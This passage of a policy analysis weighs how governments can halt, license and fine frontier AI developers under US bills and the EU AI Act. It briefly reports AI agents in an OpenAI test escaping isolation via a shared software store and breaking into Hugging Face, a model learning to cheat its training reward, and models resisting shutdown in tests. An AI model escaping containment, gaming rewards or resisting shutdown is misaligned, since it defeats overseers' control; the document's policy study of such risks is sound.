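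The main advantage of licensing is that a regulator can block a new model before any hospital or business depends on it. But safe models have to wait too. Suppose each review takes 30 days and each day's delay costs $10 million, the figure used earlier for halting Larkfield's model. Each review then costs $300 million, so licensing pays for itself only if it prevents at least one $7 billion attack for every 23 models reviewed. With shorter reviews, or a licence required only for the riskiest models, it could pay for itself by preventing far fewer attacks.

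A licensing law would still need an emergency power. Under US administrative law, an agency normally has to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins revocation proceedings. Exceptions exist for wilful violations and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action, but a company could dispute whether an exception applies.

The FRONTIER Act would require registration rather than a licence. A large developer could not train or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its owners, offices and contacts every year. The government could penalise a company for failing to file or for lying, but the bill gives it no power to reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

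Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It needed the disclaimer because it also tells officials to design a voluntary framework that resembles preclearance, under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The disclaimer makes clear that officials can't refuse permission when the 30 days are over. There is also a legal reason for it, since a president can tell officials how to use their existing powers but generally needs a statute to make private companies obtain a new kind of licence. Perez notes that the disclaimer applies only to one section of the order. A week after the order was signed, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence under export law.

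### Whether an agency should have to persuade a judge first

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on the Commerce Department and use nearly the same threshold of harm. They differ mainly on whether the department could halt a model itself or would have to persuade a judge first.

The best argument for letting the agency act without going to court first is speed. An AI agent can break into many systems while lawyers are still drafting an application. A US court can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, but much of the delay comes before that. Officials have to turn an alarming test result, which they might not yet understand themselves, into sworn evidence that a judge with no technical training can follow.

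Officials may also need to keep some evidence out of public court files, such as a working method of defeating a model's filters or intelligence about a foreign group that plans to use the model. But judges already read secret evidence in private. A special US court has approved surveillance on the basis of classified applications since the late 1970s. The need for secrecy is therefore a better reason to choose the court carefully than to bypass the courts. Secrecy can also hide mistakes from the only people able to correct them, as it may have done with the June directive.

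The usual US test for an injunction seems to favour the agency's side as well, because a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to meet it. But Congress can change the test, so it can choose how much the government must prove separately from who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court enforcing an emergency order would not need proof of irreparable harm. A law that made Commerce go to a judge first could likewise require the judge to halt a model on a small but well-supported chance of disaster.

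The first reason to require a judge's approval before a stop order is that the government may be wrong. Commerce and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the weakness in Fable 5 was, and a judge would at least have made the government describe it before the model went offline. The second reason is political abuse, which is harder to detect. The President can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and a government that disliked a developer's public statements, or wanted to help a rival, could describe its order as a safety measure. It might not even need an order, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after only a request.

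Investors also have to consider the risk of a sudden halt before they fund a model, as do customers before they build a business on one. Aviation attracts substantial investment even though the FAA can ground a fleet without a judge's approval, so the power alone doesn't prevent investment. Unclear grounds for using it are probably more damaging. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte argued that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road".

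Developers have an interest in the rules they propose. Anthropic had lost two models to an administrative order less than five months before its draft became public. The draft would require the government to go through a judge and meet a high threshold before another such order could take effect, keep other federal agencies out, and override some state laws. That all of this would benefit Anthropic doesn't prove the draft wrong, but legislators should not treat it as a neutral expert's view of how much protection developers need. They should be equally cautious when an established developer supports licensing, because it can afford an application process that might keep a smaller rival out.

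The figures from the Larkfield example allow a rough comparison of costs. A halt costs $10 million a day, while a 5 percent chance, over fourteen days, of a $7 billion attack is an expected loss of $25 million a day. Delaying a justified order therefore costs a net $15 million a day, or $45 million in total if the judge takes three days. An unjustified order costs $450 million if it lasts the full 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. On these numbers, going to a judge first is better if more than about one order in eleven would be unjustified.

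Letting the agency act at once and having a judge review the order within three days would be better still. Justified orders would take effect without delay, though each unjustified one would cost $30 million. Going to the judge first would be better only if more than 60 percent of orders were unjustified. The calculation assumes that judges always decide correctly and that an attack is equally likely on any of the fourteen days. It leaves out the influence officials gain just by threatening an order, which quick review reduces but does not remove.

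US constitutional law allows regulators to issue stop orders without a prior hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders of this kind at surface mines, noting that a mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar five-day limit, but the official who issued the order also makes the decision.

The FRONTIER Act has a more serious version of the same fault. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The developer's hearing would take place inside the department, before a person the Secretary could choose. Commerce would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. Congress could fix this by letting the developer ask the federal court in Washington to suspend a provisional order within days,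 with the order staying in force until the judge decides. It should also require Commerce to publish the order's existence and legal basis immediately, even if the technical evidence must stay secret.

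## Whether a stop order can take effect

Even a stop order that survives every legal challenge can fail, because the company that receives it may not control everything that has to stop. Regulators cannot switch off AI systems directly, so they have to rely on the companies that run the models, the surrounding software and the underlying computers.

### Who can halt what

A training run is the easiest thing to stop. It takes place in a few data centres, no customer depends on it yet, and developers save copies of the model as they go, so a pause loses little work. Perez notes that Anthropic interrupted its own training twice in early 2026. In February it rolled back one model after finding that the model had learned to cheat to earn its training reward, and in April it froze some of its training environments. The company disclosed neither interruption until August, so outsiders evidently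 can't see for themselves whether a run has stopped. After an order to stop training, the developer can still use the saved copies unless the order covers them.

A hosted model, which customers reach through the developer's servers, is almost as easy to halt. Anthropic withdrew two such models within hours in June. If cloud companies also offer the model to their own customers, the order has to cover those companies too.

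Many businesses build products on a developer's model. The developer can halt one of these products by closing the business's account, but the business may then connect its software to a rival's model. Ordering the business to switch off the product works better, and other users of the model keep their access.

An agent that works through several companies' services is much harder to stop. Suppose an importer uses an agent built on Larkfield's model to order and pay for parts. Larkfield runs the model, a cloud company hosts the agent's program, and the agent deals with a bank, an email service and suppliers' websites. If Larkfield cuts off the model, the program may still make the payments it has already queued. If the bank blocks the agent, the program may try another way to pay. If the cloud company shuts down the program, someone can restart it elsewhere. None of these steps cancels an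 order that a supplier has already accepted.

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need. He found no law in force that covers the servers, processors or power, and none that provides for a halt in several places at once.

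A halt that depends on several companies needs planning. If five companies each have a 95 percent chance of acting within an hour, and their delays are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Perez would require a plan, before deployment, that binds every company that must cooperate in a halt. The companies would also have to check that a stop command is genuine, since a criminal could otherwise use a false one to shut down a business. The agent should have no control over the stop mechanism, because some models have resisted being shut down in controlled tests.

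The hardest case is a model whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can order the developer to take down its own copy, order websites to remove theirs, and forbid businesses in its territory to use the model, but it can't retrieve the copies on private computers. Perez found no AI instrument addressed to the websites that distribute models, although other areas of law use such hubs. Search engines in the EU, for example, must sometimes remove links from the results for a person's name even though the page stays online. Taking a model off the main websites would likewise make it harder to find, but determined attackers would probably have it already. A regulator worried about such a model needs to act before its release.

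### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

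In 972 of these incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Agency orders stopped it in 58 incidents, fewer than 5 percent, and court orders in 41. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, platforms and cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in 32.

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the other systems. In 340 incidents, somebody had the means and the authority but didn't use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Legal authority was missing for software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Judges heard challenges to it, but nobody with the power to suspend it did so. Technology was missing in 2016, when the cameras of a Tesla on Autopilot didn't distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky. The car drove under the lorry,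 killing the Tesla's driver, and no system then existed that could have stopped it in time.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems without autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
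| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents acting largely by themselves | 5 | 30 | 14% |

If these figures are right, a new legal power could help quickly against fraud or biased scoring, but it would often achieve little against autonomous agents unless the law also required companies to build a way to stop the agents.

The 80 percent figure is not the rate at which regulators fail, because the database collects harms and near misses, and a halt that quietly prevented trouble may not appear in it. Perez also counted only interruptions that happened while the harm was occurring. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping centre in 2016 therefore counts as never stopped, even though no order could have arrived in time to interrupt such an accident and the centre withdrew its robots within days.

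The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable than the count of stops. In about 80 percent of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He has no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps. When he rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five. He also classified deepfakes and similar material on platforms as a legal gap, while accepting that platforms can't reliably screen for it. A reader who gave that technical problem more weight would classify many incidents as technical gaps instead. The main pattern held when he used only the incidents on which both models agreed.

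The study has little data on frontier AI. Of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Of the 51 technical gaps involving physical harm, 18 concerned chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. The study is decent evidence that institutions stop AI more often than built-in switches do, but it includes very few systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face two months after the database's cut-off.

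### Models that are still under test

That attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Because the agents were being tested, it is unclear whether a law about products on the market applied to them.

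The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Stegmüller notes in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission takes a broad view of its authority. Punto Informatico reported an official's remark that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official believed this had happened with Hugging Face. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said much the same in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission went further in a statement to Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), saying that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk begins with the model's main training run.

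*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that many lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have also warned that the rules do not cover testing.

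The sceptics seem to have the better reading of the text. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an effect on the EU market, but a provider comes under the Act by placing a model on that market. The Commission's strongest argument is probably that the Act's purpose is to address systemic risk, and it would miss some of the worst accidents if it ignored the testing period, when a developer understands a new model least. The Commission could also wait until the model went on sale and then ask whether the developer had managed the risks during training, which would be on firmer legal ground but far too late to stop an attack.

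The Commission would also have to show what effect the July attack had in Europe. On 6 November its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). October press reports had described earlier requests as questions about the incidents, but those requests were more general. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that officials had learned of some from the press. She also said that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

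Even if a court accepted the Commission's view, withdrawing a model from the market would achieve nothing if it wasn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problem. Restricting access would suit the July case much better. The Commission could perhaps request such a restriction as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but only after evaluating the model.

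The AI Kill Switch Act would leave a similar gap in the United States, because it doesn't count incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that a test stops being structured once the agents break into another company. The government might still lose, because the bill covers only systems with large sales, and a model that nobody can buy has no sales.

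Congress could keep the exclusion for tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, so that developers could safely provoke bad behaviour without risking a shutdown order. Shutdown orders would also need to cover unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act already covers internal use, but only when catastrophe is imminent, and the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met that threshold.

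### Making cloud companies carry out the order

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the companies that supply computing power as intermediaries between regulators and developers. Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised processors, and few companies can provide them. These companies would protect the models from theft, keep records of large customers' computing use, verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. The paper's examples include refusing to run an unlicensed model and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

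The proposal would give a regulator someone else to contact when the developer is slow, unwilling or unaware that its agents have escaped. It would also help with downloadable models, since running a large one at scale usually requires rented computers. Records of computing use might shorten the search for whoever is responsible, which took four days after the attack on Hugging Face.

A cloud company can see only part of what its customers do. Heim and colleagues thought it could probably tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model and measure how much computing each used. It could therefore check whether Larkfield had stopped training. Without access to Larkfield's code and data, it could not check whether a particular safety test had taken place, so it would be a poor judge of when training should resume.

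The records could expose customers' confidential work, and some of the largest cloud companies develop AI themselves, so a customer might be handing information to a competitor. A mistaken cutoff could take down a hospital's booking system along with the agent the regulator wanted to stop, if both depended on the same service. Cloud companies might also cut off too many customers, because a regulator would punish them for ignoring an order but perhaps not for applying it too widely. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so the company under investigation would have to enforce the order against itself.

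Perez's version deals with some of these problems. An agency could order computing and hosting companies to interrupt a specific activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, state the conditions for restarting and expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it. Affected parties would get a prompt review. These limits are sensible, but the law should also protect cloud companies that follow an order in good faith and compensate customers cut off by mistake.

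Voluntary cooperation is the alternative, and it has partly worked before. When the Conficker worm began spreading in late 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. A participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because members would have quit. A cloud company may be even less willing to cut off a customer that pays it billions of dollars.

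Some researchers propose building the control into the processors, which would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their authorisation. In an emergency, a regulator would not have to find every server. But whoever issued the renewals could shut down a large part of the economy by mistake or under political pressure, and would be an obvious target for hackers. It would be unwise to build such a system before anyone has shown that it can be secure.

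Heim and colleagues acknowledged that AI work could move to countries with weaker rules, and concluded that their scheme needed many governments to adopt it.

### Orders against foreign companies

Most of the providers that the Commission supervises are based outside the EU. Article 54 of the AI Act requires them to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there. Only open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

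The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but usually can't switch off a model on servers in California. The Act's fines for model providers also apply to the provider, not the representative. The Commission's leverage comes from the provider's European assets and its wish to keep selling in Europe. It therefore has considerable leverage over OpenAI or Google, but much less over a company that releases its weights for free and has no European business.

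The Commission's power to withdraw a model extends only to the EU market. The model can keep running elsewhere, so a criminal outside Europe can still use it to attack a European hospital. Courts have disagreed about whether to order the removal of search results worldwide. Perez contrasts a Canadian Supreme Court decision that upheld such an order with an EU judgment that did not require worldwide removal. For models, the text of Article 93 seems to limit withdrawal to the EU market.

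A local ban can still have effects abroad if the developer can't tell its users apart, as when Anthropic withdrew its models from Americans as well as foreigners in June. But blocking a region is much easier than checking nationality. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running elsewhere while it was unavailable in Italy, and developers that had to withdraw a model from Europe would probably do the same. Pandit adds that a provider can claim to have shut down the offending model and moved to another, so the order should cover successors that share the fault.

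The US government may also resist. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its digital competition rules, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. The Google case suggests that such anger does not always prevent a penalty. Withdrawing a leading American model would be harder, because European businesses would lose a tool they use and might join the US government in objecting.

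The US government can also affect what European regulators know about a model. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export controls, The New Indian Express reported, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. During such a delay, the Commission would have to rely on the developer's own tests, or whatever the US government chose to share, to decide whether to halt a model.

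## Fines and daily penalties

A regulator that cannot switch off a model itself has to make disobedience expensive for the developer. Whether a fine does so depends on its size, the chance that the developer will have to pay it, and what the developer earns by breaking the rule.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will compare the fine it expects with its profit from the breach, an idea that the economist Gary Becker developed in 1968. If *F* is the fine, *p* the probability of having to pay it and *G* the gain from the breach, the fine deters when

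*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has an annual turnover of €20 billion and would earn an extra €1 billion by skipping a safety test and releasing a model before a rival does. (All figures here are invented.) The law caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million. If Larkfield puts its chance of paying the maximum at 30 percent, its expected fine is €180 million. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum, it would still gain €400 million. At 30 percent odds, only a fine above €3.3 billion, or about 17 percent of turnover, would deter it.

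The same cap works much better against breaches that save a company little money. If it costs Larkfield €2 million to prepare a summary of its training data, a 5 percent chance of a €50 million fine is enough to make it do the work. So a cap of this size could get companies to complete most of the paperwork but still fail to deter breaches when they are racing to release a model and have the most to gain.

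Larkfield may have more to lose than the fine. If getting caught also cost it €500 million in cancelled contracts, its total loss at the maximum fine would be €1.1 billion. It would then comply if it thought its chance of getting caught and paying the maximum was above 91 percent.

A legislature could instead tie the fine to the gain. US federal courts may fine a convicted offender up to twice the gain from the crime. Here that would be €2 billion, which would deter Larkfield if the chance of being fined were above 50 percent. But a regulator would struggle to prove how much of a model's income came from releasing it a few weeks early.

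A daily penalty is another way around the cap. At €20 million a day, the total reaches Larkfield's €1 billion gain in 50 days. It also gives a company a reason to stop quickly, whereas a single fine stays the same however long the violation continues.

The total can mislead, though, because a company decides each day whether to obey based on what another day of defiance would earn. If the €1 billion comes in evenly over 100 days, Larkfield earns €10 million a day and loses money every day it holds out. If it comes in evenly over 25 days, Larkfield earns €40 million a day, so it will hold out for all 25, pay €500 million and keep €500 million. A daily penalty therefore has to exceed the daily gain, and it does nothing about a breach that nobody has discovered.

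### What Article 101 allows

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider broke a duty, gave misleading information, ignored a request for corrective measures or refused access to its model.

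Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusing information. This seems to come from Article 99(5), which *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, links to misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. A lower ceiling would have been a bad idea for frontier models, because Larkfield would risk at most €200 million for withholding a test result that could expose it to a €600 million fine. A single ceiling weakens the incentive to withhold results but doesn't remove it, since a hidden result may never be discovered.

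Offering too little access could also count as refusing it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, says that the Commission's evaluators may need access to everything a provider's own employees can use, including the model's weights. It also forbids technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. A provider that offered only the filtered version its customers use could therefore be fined if the Commission had asked for more.

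When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also consider commitments the provider made, including those in the EU's code of practice, so a company that signed the code may pay less. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 probably does not allow daily penalties. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in the sentence about how to set the amount, but no paragraph gives the Commission the power to impose one. The July regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. EU law requires sanctions to have a clear legal basis, and neither mention is a convincing one. The Commission could perhaps send a new request each time a provider ignored the last one, and fine the provider again, but each fine would need its own findings and hearing.

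The Commission does have daily penalties for some AI systems, which Parliament and the member states added to the Act in July. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reproduces the text as *Article 75c* on its website about the Act. The article covers systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office may use daily penalties to make these companies answer questions, accept an inspection, correct a fault or keep a binding commitment. Article 75c also allows fines for breaching a binding commitment, which Article 101 does not explicitly do.

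The daily penalty is capped at 5 percent of average daily turnover. For a company with Larkfield's annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, so the penalties would take a year to reach €1 billion. Someone could read the clumsy wording as 5 percent of *annual* turnover for each day, but a court is unlikely to accept that reading because it would mean €1 billion a day.

The AI Office could presumably use daily penalties to enforce an order about ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on its own model. But if OpenAI refused to hand over documents about the underlying model, the AI Office could only impose a fine, even though the safety duties in Article 55 are meant to control the model's dangerous capabilities. The next amendment to the Act should extend daily penalties to model providers and set them above what a large developer earns in a day.

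### Time limits and access to the evidence

The Commission has written two sets of procedural rules, and only one is definitely in force. The July regulation, which covers fines on model providers under Article 101, took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The second set covers AI systems under Article 75c. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Commission published it as a draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. It was apparently still a draft on 19 November, the date of the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute broadly supported the draft but wanted better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

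Under the July regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, on the day it ends. Each step in the investigation restarts the period, including a request for documents, a request for access to the model or an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends in court. If Larkfield ended its breach by running the missing test on 1 June 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 June 2032 to fine it. A request for documents in May 2032 would give the Commission another five years. According to Rijo, the October draft works similarly, with six kinds of step that restart the period.

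A ten-year period gives the Commission plenty of time to fine a company, but a fine that late would deter very little. To a company that expects to earn 10 percent a year on its money, €600 million payable in ten years is worth about €230 million today. By then the managers who chose to skip the test may have left, and the model will be long obsolete. The long period is useful mainly for breaches that a company has hidden well.

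Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, with annexes. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and they can't tell the company what they read. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold documents even from them.

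Some restriction on access to the file is necessary because it may contain a rival's test methods or a whistleblower's account. But the restriction is harder on an AI developer than on most companies, because the engineers who trained the model are best able to explain a strange test result, and they may not see the full data behind it. An outside expert would have to work out what went wrong without asking them about the confidential parts. The expert can ask for a version that the engineers may read, but only within a week of getting access, and the Commission will grant the request only in exceptional cases.

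The July regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power that could matter more than any fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence appears on first examination to show one.

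A provider would have good grounds for challenging such an order. The AI Act lets the Commission write procedural rules for evaluations and for fining cases, but it doesn't mention interim measures against models, and Article 101 doesn't list ignoring such a measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission could argue that a power to investigate breaches is of little use if the harm happens first, but putting the power to order interim measures in the Act itself would be safer.

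### Penalties in American laws and bills

American laws mostly set penalties as fixed sums. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million and $30 million.

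Christoph calculates that 3 percent of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A $1 million penalty is roughly nine thousand times smaller. It might still embarrass the company, and a state attorney general might find many violations in one case, but the sum itself could hardly influence when the company releases a model.

Illinois legislators passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three states' laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, and notes that the draft structures penalties differently. The Attorney General would enforce the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Senators Schatz and Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board would set the figure at $250,000.

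The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has by far the largest daily penalties of these American measures. It would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to maintain a way to shut a system down, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either penalty, and would have to consider the company's good faith and whether it reported the violation itself. Companies would not be penalized for a trivial violation or technical defect that they correct within 30 days of discovering it, which would give them a reason to look for their own mistakes.

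Two other bills set a minimum penalty instead of a maximum. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, before the U.S. Senate, would require developers to give the government information about their advanced systems and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another bill, which would let the National Security Agency test models. A company that refused access could have to pay at least $100,000 a day while its model remained available. A minimum protects the regulator from pressure to settle for a token sum. But it can be too harsh on a small company that has made an honest mistake, and officials may then decide not to bring the case.

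The table shows these penalties for the invented developer with a turnover of 20 billion and a gain of 1 billion, treating dollars and euros as equal in value. The figures are for one continuing violation at the maximum penalty, except where the law sets only a minimum.

| Law or bill | Penalty | What it takes to reach 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (models) | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not possible with one fine, which stops at 600 million |
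| EU AI Act, Article 75c (some AI systems) | 5% of average daily turnover per day | 365 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1,000 violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 334 violations |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | 1,000 days |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 4,000 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most violations | $2 million per day | 500 days |
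| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | $20 million per day | 50 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million per day | At most 1,000 days |

The amounts could be larger in practice, because a penalty "per violation" depends on how a court counts violations. If Larkfield released five versions of a model without testing them, the government could claim five violations, and the FRONTIER Act's total would reach 1 billion in 200 days. Larkfield would reply that it made a single decision. A legislature can prevent this argument by stating whether each model, each duty or each day counts as a separate violation.

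One advantage of fixed sums over percentages is that they don't depend on revenue. A new developer might have a dangerous model and hardly any sales, in which case Article 101 would limit its fine to €15 million. The best design would probably combine the two, capping fines at a percentage of revenue for large companies and at a substantial fixed sum for small ones.

### How often regulators fine, and what it changes

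The Commission has issued far more preliminary findings than fines under the Digital Services Act, which suggests that model providers will face many accusations before many fines. The maximum fine under that act is 6 percent of turnover, twice that of Article 101, but Christoph notes that the early cases produced no fines in the first year. The first fine came in December 2025, 17 months after X received the preliminary findings. The Commission fined X €120 million for designing its blue check marks deceptively, keeping a poor public archive of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data.

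A law can be working even if it leads to few fines. On the day it fined X, the Commission closed part of a case against TikTok, which it had also accused of keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. TikTok had promised to improve the archive, and the Commission made the promises binding. Preliminary findings can prompt such promises because the company knows that a fine may follow. But the threat will fade if the Commission never carries it out. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its AI powers, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. On 6 November, three months in, the AI Office was still sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

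In 2026, China fined companies that offer AI companions, moving from rules to penalties faster in that part of the industry. The fines are evidence that China is willing to punish consumer services, but they provide little evidence of how a fine would affect a developer's decision about whether to release a dangerous model.

The best evidence that enforcement changes companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent at the inspected workplaces, compared with the others. The researchers found no sign that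 inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

Because the agency chose at random, the inspections very probably caused the difference. But an inspection includes advice, an order to fix what the inspector finds and sometimes a fine, so we can't tell from the study how much the fines contributed. Haviland and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these effects in Pennsylvania factories. They found that injuries fell by 19 to 24 percent a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but found no effect from inspections without one. This is weaker evidence, since inspectors penalise the factories with the most faults, which also have the most room to improve. They also found no effect in workplaces with more than 250 employees, and frontier developers are much larger than that.

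Both studies concern hazards that an inspector can see, such as an unguarded saw, and injuries that are common enough to count. AI catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to measure a 9 percent fall in them, but the value of a high chance of inspection probably carries over. In the deterrence formula, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *F*, and it doesn't require parliament to raise the cap. California has far too many workplaces to inspect each one every year, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator could examine all of them. It would be harder for the regulator to find a breach that a company wants to hide.

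### Harm beyond the company's means, and fines as a price

Fines can't deter a company from risking more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose Larkfield is worth €30 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing €200 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is €2 billion a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much each year to remove the danger. But Larkfield can lose at most €30 billion, so its own expected loss is €300 million a year. If it thinks only of its owners, it will spend no more than that on removing the danger, however large a fine the law allows.

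After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP paid more than $60 billion in fines, compensation and clean-up costs, and survived because it was one of the largest companies in the world. A smaller driller would have gone bankrupt and left others to pay. Several frontier developers depend on investors' money and might do the same after a catastrophe.

The regulator can solve this problem by fining the breach before it causes any harm. Larkfield can afford a €600 million fine for a missed test, and the fine doesn't need to match the scale of the possible disaster, as long as it exceeds what Larkfield saves by skipping the test. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized harms, since an insurer would charge a careless developer more. For a harm that could bankrupt the insurer too, the regulator needs a stop order.

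Some companies will also treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and late arrivals there roughly doubled and stayed high even after the centres dropped it. The parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they paid for rather than an imposition on the teachers.

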